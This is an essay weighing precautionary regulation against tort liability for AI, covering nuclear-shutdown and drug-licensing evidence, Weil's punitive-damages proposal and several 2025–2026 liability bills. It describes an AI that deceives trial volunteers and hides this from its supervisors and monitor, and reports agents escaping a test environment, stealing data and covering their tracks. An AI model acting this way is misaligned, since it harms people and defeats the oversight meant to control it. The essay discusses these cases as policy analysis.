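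The best reply is that the mere possibility of catastrophe shouldn't be enough to justify precaution. Steel requires evidence, Gardiner requires realistic threats, and even the strong version that Sunstein attacks requires some scientific plausibility. Physicists have measured how carbon dioxide traps heat, whereas each step from a carbon tax to nuclear war is a guess. This reply is harder to apply to advanced AI, because the case for catastrophe rests partly on experiments with existing models and partly on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

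Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), where he set out to prove that the principle conflicts with basic rules of rational choice. He used a modest version of the principle, under which, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the one less likely to do so is preferable. One of the rules of rational choice requires a willingness to make trade-offs, so that if an option's non-fatal results get worse, some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

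Suppose option A has a 1% chance of a fatal outcome and is otherwise worth 100. Option B has the same chance but is otherwise worth only 90, so it is worse. By the trade-off rule, lowering B's fatal chance far enough, say to 0.8%, makes the two options equally good. But B is now less likely to be fatal, so the precautionary principle ranks it strictly above A, which contradicts the trade-off rule.

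Defenders of the principle could avoid Peterson's proof by rejecting the trade-off rule and holding that no gain can make up for a higher chance of death, but few people live like that, as Harsanyi's New Yorker showed. A better reply, which Thomas Boyer-Kassem makes among others in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), is that Peterson has misstated the principle. The Rio text, for example, doesn't require anyone to rank options by their chance of a fatal outcome. The proof therefore refutes a rule that puts safety before everything else, but not the weak versions or Steel's version. Peterson later suggested treating precaution as a guide to belief, arguing that wrongly believing a safe substance to be toxic is usually less harmful than the opposite mistake.

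### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more practical objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can tell in advance which of thousands of suspected dangers are real, so a society that tries to prevent them all will spend most of its effort on the wrong ones. It will also give up wealth and knowledge that would have helped it cope with the dangers it failed to foresee. He called the attempt to prevent harm in advance "anticipation" and the ability to recover from harm and learn from it "resilience".

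One of Wildavsky's examples was jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the week. A rule against anything that adds to risk would stop people from running and leave them with weaker hearts. Wildavsky thought new technology was often like this, and that requiring proof of safety before use amounted to demanding trial without error.

He accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know how to prevent it, and recommended resilience for surprises. He therefore disagreed most with defenders of precaution about uncertainty, which they consider the strongest reason to restrict a product and he considered a reason to keep experimenting.

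Trial and error works only if people notice the errors in time and survive them. The European Environment Agency, whose case studies the OECD summarizes, found that harm had usually spread well beyond what the first warnings described before there was strong evidence of it. The agency also noted that companies may have modified the technology by then, which lets them claim again that it is safe. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they could easily make the same claim. Wildavsky's approach suits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because users soon find out and the developer can fix it, but not an error that would leave nobody able to correct it.

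### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. By May 2012, every reactor in the country had shut down. Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) investigated whether the higher prices killed people by discouraging them from heating their homes.

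Because prices rose much more in some regions than in others, the three economists could separate the effect of prices from events that affected the whole country. They used monthly data on 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on reactors for 28% of its electricity, but by 15% in the Chugoku region, which had relied on them for only 3%.

Researchers found that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of about two months because people learned of the new price from their bills. Each extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.03% compared with an hour at 15–19°C, and by roughly another 0.01% when electricity was 10% more expensive. The extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, with no clear effect on respiratory deaths.

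This came to 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over four years. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the nationwide total would be more than 4,500. By comparison, scientists projected about 130 deaths from the accident's radiation, and another 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation by March 2015.

The claim that the higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country. The 1,280 deaths attributed to higher prices in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation combined. The national figure is based on the assumption that the rest of Japan has similar weather and responds to prices in the same way. However, the evacuation was itself a precaution. If the deaths from it count as harm caused by caution, caution looks much worse, although the evacuation also spared people some radiation.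 Sunstein had cited similar doubts about the Soviet Union's relocation of 400,000 people after the Chernobyl accident.

Neidell and colleagues didn't estimate how many accidents the shutdown might have prevented, and they acknowledge that a meltdown can be catastrophic. Their total also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would strengthen the case against the shutdown.

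Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. They used hourly power-plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate the effects of the closures, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

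In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. The figure in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* comes from that version. The size of the harm is therefore less certain than the headline suggests, but Jarvis and colleagues found in both versions that the phase-out did more harm than good.

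### Drug licensing

The record of drug regulation is more mixed. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She was still waiting for that evidence when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the malformations in late 1961. The American distributor had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, so the country did have cases, but only a handful.

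Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Until then, a new drug could go on sale after a set period unless the FDA objected. Under the amendments, a new drug could not be sold until the agency approved it, and the manufacturer had to show that it was effective as well as safe. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so her success is good evidence for checking safety before sale but not for requiring proof of effectiveness.

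In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962, but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to them. He found little sign that the amendments had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

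Later work weakened this conclusion. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research became less productive in both countries during the 1960s, though the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused only part of the fall. The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 products that had gone on sale before the amendments and found that roughly 1,050 of them didn't work, so patients would have lost little if drugs like those had been kept off the market.

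Kelsey's caution proved justified within about a year because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug. Americans learned from other countries' trial and error, which did terrible harm to families there. A regulator can't learn in this way about a catastrophe that would affect every country at once.

### Objections to approving AI models in advance

European companies have turned the complaint about lost benefits into a principle of their own. In 2013, the European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank, proposed an innovation principle, under which officials would assess how every policy or regulatory decision affects innovation. The OECD notes that the principle has no legal basis comparable to that of the precautionary principle, though the European Commission has used it as a policy tool. In its mild form, it only requires officials to consider lost benefits, which Sunstein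 already wants them to do. The science-policy scholar Andy Stirling replies that precaution is meant to steer innovation, not block it. The two principles conflict only when officials have to decide how much danger to accept for a given benefit, and neither provides a way to decide.

Howell (2024), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk-management rules can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Risk management assumes that people know what could go wrong, but with generative AI they often don't, because both the models and the societies that use them are complex. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write separate rules for particular uses and rely on redress and insurance to deal with the harm that occurs.

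Howell's view is close to Wildavsky's and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Rules based on use make sense for a model that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, since the danger depends on the task and an existing agency often knows the field. They fit less well when someone uses a general-purpose model to help make a biological weapon, which is already a crime, or when a model escapes its developer's control during testing, before it has any customers. Howell starts from the same lack of knowledge that leads others to maximin, but her conclusion follows only if society can withstand the harm it will learn from.

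In September 2026, David Sacks argued that existing law makes prior approval unnecessary. Sacks advises President Trump on science and technology, and was the White House's AI czar until March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for AI companies to slow down together with government help, including an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes a post in which he told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

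His argument has some force, because developers know more about their models than any agency does, and having to pay for the harm would give them a reason to use that knowledge. An approval process also takes time, and Sacks had warned in June that an "FDA for AI" could lose the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that such an agency could punish companies the government dislikes. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that AI companies already face "significant liability" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

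Sacks supports some oversight. In a Bloomberg interview, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarized in Chinese, he endorsed standards for transparency and for truly independent audits. He also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies are responsible for their models under product liability law.

That last point is less settled than he suggests. American legislators and campaigners are still trying to establish that AI models count as products, which would be unnecessary if product liability clearly covered them already. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court (Faegre Drinker (2025)). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model state law in July 2026 that would do much the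 same for frontier models (Tsalidis (2026), in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*).

Constantin presents Europe as having already chosen what Sacks recommends, because the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But the EU also has the AI Act, so it combines liability with regulation, as the United States does for drugs. Requiring approval before sale removes liability afterwards only if legislators or courts make approved products immune from lawsuits. Sacks has a good argument against giving AI companies that immunity, but it isn't an argument against testing their models before sale.

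Cato's worry about favouritism doesn't clearly support his position either. The centre-left think tank Third Way points out in *Check Before Launch* that the White House already controls releases through executive orders and export rules. It recommends replacing this improvised system with a mandatory review under transparent rules. Officials who can already block a model may have fewer chances to abuse that power if they must follow a published procedure.

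### Catastrophes with no agreed upper limit

The nuclear studies are the strongest evidence that precaution can cause deaths, but they concern a danger that people can roughly estimate. Suppose that closing Germany's reactors cost €5 billion a year, which is within the published range, and that a major accident would cost €200 billion, roughly what Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost. The closures would then be worthwhile only if the reactors would otherwise have had at least a 2.5% chance of a major accident each year, or about one accident every 40 years, and their actual risk was almost certainly lower.

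If the worst case were larger, a lower probability would justify the same expense. For a loss of €200 trillion, about two years of the whole world's output, a yearly chance of 1 in 40,000 would be enough. There is no agreed figure for the loss from human extinction, and as the figure rises, the probability needed to justify the precaution falls towards zero. The OECD objects that debates about nuclear power dwell on the extreme accident and neglect the average risk. This criticism is fair when extreme accidents contribute little to the average, but they may contribute most of it when the probability distribution has a fat tail, as Weitzman feared for the climate.

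So the finding that a precaution did more harm than good doesn't carry over to AI, but the reason for the harm does. People replaced what they had given up with something dangerous. If a regulator holds back one company's model, customers may likewise turn to a less careful competitor, perhaps in another country. If advanced AI could also prevent a pandemic or a war, both restricting it and allowing it may risk a catastrophe with no agreed upper limit, and the regulator again faces Manson's problem of deciding which story to believe.

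Neidell and colleagues also distinguish closing existing reactors, which are cheap to run, from building new ones, which is expensive. Their evidence is mainly about closing plants that millions of people relied on for heat. The nearest equivalent in AI would be withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already use every day. Testing a new model for a few weeks before release is much less disruptive, because nobody depends on it yet.

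## The case for making AI developers pay for harm

Like Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to make AI companies pay for harm instead of writing new safety rules for them. In September 2026, he told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Both men think existing law is enough, but many other supporters of liability want to make it stricter.

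### Safety work that no rule requires

Strict liability gives a company more reason to improve safety than negligence does. Suppose every AI company runs the same safety tests, and one company's model passes them but still causes $50 million of harm a year. The company thinks of a new way to monitor the model, which would cost $10 million a year and prevent $30 million of the harm. Under negligence, a court would probably decide that the usual tests amount to reasonable care. The victims would then bear the $50 million, and the company would gain nothing by spending the $10 million. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm, so the new method would save it a net $20 million a year.

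In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks making developers pay for harm matters a great deal because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices, but they have few ways to make them discover new ones.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see more value in negligence liability. A court may find a company careless for ignoring safety standards that the rest of the industry follows, even if no regulator requires them. Negligence can therefore push careless companies to meet industry standards, though it gives the leading ones little reason to go further. They also warn that it can discourage a company from studying its own model, because a record that the company knew of a danger helps claimants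 prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the record matters much less, since the company pays whether or not it knew.

### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought the choice depends on four things:

1. Knowledge: liability works better if companies know more about the risks than regulators do.
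2. Ability to pay: liability works worse if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
3. Chance of a lawsuit: liability works worse if victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them.
4. Administrative cost: courts need to act only after an accident, while an agency has to supervise everyone.

Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost usually favor liability, but that harms that are very large or hard to trace favor regulation. He expected many dangerous activities to need both.

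AI developers meet the first condition fairly well, because they can run experiments on a model before anyone else has seen it. But a company can know a lot about its model and still misjudge the danger. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the risks. The threat of damages does little to deter a company that is sure nothing will go wrong.

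Whether an AI company can pay for harm depends on the size of the harm. A large company can easily compensate the owner of a hacked bank account, but it couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of damages would not fully deter it from risking one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

The third condition is harder to meet for small harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. After a catastrophe, investigators would look much harder for the cause, although the developer, the business that adapted the model and the person who used it might all blame one another. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate damage.

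The fourth condition usually favors liability because an agency would have to inspect thousands of businesses that never hurt anyone. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible harm. Lawsuits over AI are also likely to be long and technical.

Shavell's conditions therefore support liability for everyday AI harms that victims can notice, and regulation for catastrophes. Weil thinks liability, with some changes, could deal with catastrophes too.

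### Weil's proposal

Weil would begin by making developers strictly liable. American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Judges ask how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. In a longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous too. Most of these factors support his argument, because few companies do this work and care alone may not remove the danger, but the social value of AI counts against it.

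Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil therefore proposes charging for catastrophic risk earlier, when a company causes a near miss, a limited harm that reveals the danger of a far larger one. The court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the volunteers seriously ill, and they sue. The system has caused limited harm, but it has shown that it will deceive people to achieve its goals, and its developers could not have been confident that it would do no worse.

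Suppose 100 volunteers each suffered $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each volunteer therefore receives an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

Whether $2 billion is the right amount depends on how often dangerous systems cause near misses. Imagine 500 deployments, each with a 0.2% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that on average one of them does. If each of the other 499 ends in a near miss and a $2 billion award, the companies pay $998 billion, almost the entire expected loss. But if only 50 of them end in a near miss, the companies pay $100 billion, a tenth of the loss. Each award would then have to be $20 billion, or $200 million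 per claimant, to cover the expected loss. Punitive damages that large might themselves be more than some companies could pay.

The jury also has to estimate the probability. If one side's expert put the risk at 0.02% and the other's at 2%, the award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil admits that the estimate is difficult and has encouraged safety researchers to develop better methods. He replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it before the system has failed, when they know less. This is a good reply, but a jury that overestimates the risk may bankrupt the developer, whereas a regulator who does so may hold back a useful model.

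Basing punitive damages on the size of the risk could also discourage companies from researching how their models could cause a catastrophe, because that research might be the best evidence of the risk. Strict liability was supposed to remove this reason to avoid research. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to do the research, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest for negligence.

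Finally, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for potentially more dangerous models. A developer pays damages after the harm, often years later, but it would have to pay premiums as soon as it deployed a model. The insurer would also provide a second opinion on the model's safety, which matters if the developer is overconfident. A company that could not afford a policy or raise enough money from investors to insure itself could not deploy the model.

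Van der Merwe and his co-authors also see some promise in compulsory insurance. But they note that insurers usually cap payouts, and that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers. Insurers might also refuse to cover a risk that nobody can measure. If they all refused, Weil's rule would come close to banning the most capable models without any official having decided to do so. Weil accepts that this part of his proposal is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation.

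### Legal obstacles

Courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. In the clinical trial example, the developers probably believed their system was safe, so the volunteers would have trouble proving either. Weil thinks this requirement makes little sense if the aim is to deter risks that ordinary compensation doesn't cover. He argues that state courts or legislators could drop it.

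The size of the award is a harder problem. The $2 billion in punitive damages in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process would rarely allow a ratio above single digits. A state legislature can't change that limit. At nine to one, the volunteers could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

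Weil notes that some precedents support much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage if it had succeeded, which resembles a near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm they may consider is harm to the claimant. Almost all the victims of Weil's imagined catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. His best argument would be that the award is a charge for creating a risk, not a punishment for an injury, but the courts may not accept it.

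Strict liability faces obstacles too. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground for a dangerous object once it leaves the manufacturer's control. An AI developer arguably keeps control of a model that customers use through the developer's own servers, but it clearly gives up control if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

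Even compulsory insurance might require a change in the law. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, because the defendant is supposed to feel the punishment. If that rule applied, the insurance would not cover the part of the award meant to reflect catastrophic risk.

A near miss also gives nobody grounds to sue unless it harms someone. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment in 2026, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, could try to recover its losses in court. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the agents just before they got out, the agents would have been equally dangerous, but no outsider would have had a claim, whereas a regulator could investigate in either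 case.

### Liability first or regulation first

Van der Merwe and his co-authors want both liability and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives, and as a supplement afterwards. They also think lawsuits have some advantages over regulation. Courts can judge each case on its facts while an agency is still updating its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Weil would make liability the center of AI policy and use regulation where liability fails.

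One of their objections is that strict liability could stop companies from releasing models that do more good than harm. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits. This is true only if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, bring everyone else $5 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $4 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release it.

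Weil proposes that the government subsidise research that benefits others, as Congress already does, and still make companies pay for the harm they cause. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 billion would be enough. But officials would need a rough idea of how much good each kind of AI development does, and Weil doubts that agencies can estimate such things well when they write safety rules. His stronger argument is that developers can often reduce risks without giving up much of the benefit, in which case strict liability mostly pushes them to do so.

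Their next objection is that lawsuits are slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Weil accepts this and wants legislators to set the rules in advance, because expecting liability is enough to change what companies do now. But one attraction of liability is that it already exists, while new regulation has to get through Congress or a state legislature, and Weil's version would also need legislation to arrive in time.

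Weil also accepts that liability has limits. If dangerous systems rarely cause small accidents before a catastrophe, developers have little reason to fear punitive damages. A developer might also find cheap ways to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the clinical trial example, it could stop selling its system to drug companies, which would avoid lawsuits from volunteers but leave the system just as deceptive.

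Tort law cannot address some harms. Neither side thinks it can do much about election interference. Weil gives another example involving Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But if Chinese companies learned from the model and began to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out an unsafe system, no court would make Meta pay for the harm that system caused. Weil therefore thinks some direct regulation of published models may be justified. He also wants the government to help protect models against hackers working for foreign states, because companies may be unable to stop them no matter how much liability they face.

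### Bills and drafts

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that on 9 October 2026 the Trump administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they failed to. She also reports that few precedents address whether the developer or the user of an AI agent should pay for the damage it does. Several legislators and one campaign group have tried to settle this question.

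| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and in some cases the businesses and people who use their systems | Injury, death, damage to property, and financial, reputational or psychological harm | Reasonable care for design and warnings; strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
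| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (Future of Life Institute) | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | Model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers | Harm caused by their AI agents | Strict liability | Discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 |
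| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by AI agents | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge of the danger for operators | Announced on 1 October 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers the widest range of harms. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would find it harder to argue that the harmful behavior wasn't part of the design. But a claimant who blames the design usually has to prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A family whose child was harmed by a chatbot might point to a rival product with better safeguards, but no such alternative would exist for a new kind of failure that no company knows how to prevent.

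The bill gives such a victim some help. They wouldn't need to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The victim could also rely on strict liability, but would still have to show that the product was defective.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill also lets the claimant sue the deployer, meaning the business or person that uses the system, as if it were the developer. This would help victims of moderate harms, but after a catastrophe, a hospital or shop that had used the model would be even less able to pay than the developer.

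The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would not require victims to prove a defect. It declares the development, training and release of the most capable models to be abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants courts to do. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence.

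If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that paid could seek a share from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or versions others made from it. The bill would exempt users, universities and businesses that only use or resell the model, and would cancel contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

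But the bill lacks Weil's other two measures, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance, and its strict liability begins only when the harm is already very large. The 100 sick volunteers in Weil's example, with $10 million of harm between them, would fall far below the threshold and have to sue under ordinary law. If the system later caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, its developer would be liable for all of it but unable to pay. The bill is most useful between these extremes, for example after an accident that caused $5 billion of damage, which a large company could afford. It also adds up harms over 12 months, so a developer could reach the threshold through many smaller accidents.

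The Future of Life Institute's separate bill on product liability (2026) treats a model's developer as its manufacturer, unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could also hold distributors and deployers liable, with each party's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm.

Stanciuc reports that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make developers responsible for harm caused by AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties are people who never used the agent or agreed to the developer's terms, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers it attacked. The draft could therefore cover a near miss, unlike the institute's catastrophe bill, but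 ordinary compensation would not make developers pay for the larger danger that the near miss revealed.

The Hawley and Murphy bill is meant to fix a gap in criminal law. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

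Hawley described his plan as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). As 葉 describes the bill, however, its standard for developers is closer to negligence. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy added that executives could go to prison. That threat might deter managers whose company couldn't pay damages, but prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

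Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm had urged senators to go further and make developers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

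Other senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking those precautions. Courts usually apply a duty of care after an accident, but this proposal would let an official check compliance before anyone was hurt. Hawley also wants more than lawsuits, and is a sponsor of another bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

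## The case for treating AI developers like fossil-fuel producers

The bills from Hawley, Trahan and the Future of Life Institute mostly concern harm that a court could trace to a particular AI system. Some harm may be more diffuse, such as a general rise in cyberattacks. Harm from climate change is similarly diffuse, because no flood results from one company's oil alone. Several writers have therefore compared AI developers with fossil-fuel producers, making four separate arguments.

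| Argument | General premise | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs to outsiders | A company that profits from a product should pay the costs it imposes on other people | AI developers profit from models that impose costs on people who never bought them | Developers should pay those costs |
| Shares | If a few companies supply most of a harmful product, a government can divide the cost among them by contribution | A few developers supply most of the advanced AI in use | A government can divide the cost of AI harm among them |
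| Knowledge | A company that knows its product is dangerous and carries on is more to blame than one that doesn't know | AI developers know that their models are dangerous and carry on | Developers are more to blame for the harm |
| Customers' use | A producer shares responsibility for harm its customers do if it could have foreseen and prevented it | Developers can foresee some misuse of their models and prevent some of it | Developers share responsibility for that misuse |

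One can accept some of these arguments and reject others. Under the first, a developer might owe money even if nobody could have known that its model was dangerous. The second provides a way to divide the costs but no reason to make anyone pay them.

Heede (2022) makes all four arguments about fossil fuels in *The Evolution of Corporate Accountability for Climate Change*. He calculates that the twenty largest producers supplied the fuels behind 35% of the world's fossil-fuel emissions from 1965 to 2020. About seven-eighths of the emissions he attributes to producers come from customers using the fuel, and the rest from extracting, refining and delivering it. An oil company held responsible only for its own operations would therefore be responsible for very little of the damage.

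But Heede charges each company less than its full percentage, because drivers, airlines, power companies and farmers contributed too. He started from an estimate that climate change will cost the world $99 trillion by 2050, and assigned $5.5 trillion of that, less than 6%, to the twenty largest producers. A government has to decide how much of the cost producers should bear before dividing it among them, and it can't decide that from emissions data alone.

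### Frazier's cost-recovery law

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposed a cost-recovery law for AI, also called a superfund law, which bills past producers for public costs in proportion to their contribution. Its model is Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of 2024, which makes companies responsible for more than 1 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases strictly liable for a proportional share of what climate change costs the state, including damage from events like the floods of July 2023. Vermont planned to spend the money on repairs and on preparing for later disasters. New York enacted a similar law in December 2024, and opponents soon challenged it in court.

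Frazier would bill two groups, the first of which is AI developers. Suppose cyberattacks increase noticeably over five years, and investigators can trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI. The developers of the models behind those advances would then pay part of what governments spent recovering from the attacks. Frazier points out that a developer could avoid such costs by not releasing a model likely to help attackers.

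The second group is large companies that adopt AI. Frazier thinks economists could work out over several years how much unemployment AI has caused and which employers contributed most. Those employers would help pay to support and retrain the workers who lost their jobs. He wouldn't penalise a company that introduced AI gradually to protect jobs.

The unemployment example fits the comparison poorly, since it is like billing airlines instead of oil companies for climate change. It is also a weaker example of costs to outsiders than a cyberattack, whose victims have a much clearer complaint. A company that wins customers with a better product puts its rivals' employees out of work too, and governments usually support those workers from general taxes.

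Frazier thinks dividing liability among AI developers may be easier than people expect, because there are so few of them. He counts 45 foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products are built) from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that some have more than 100 million monthly users. But he doesn't give a formula, and neither number measures harm, since an obscure model might help more hackers than a popular one.

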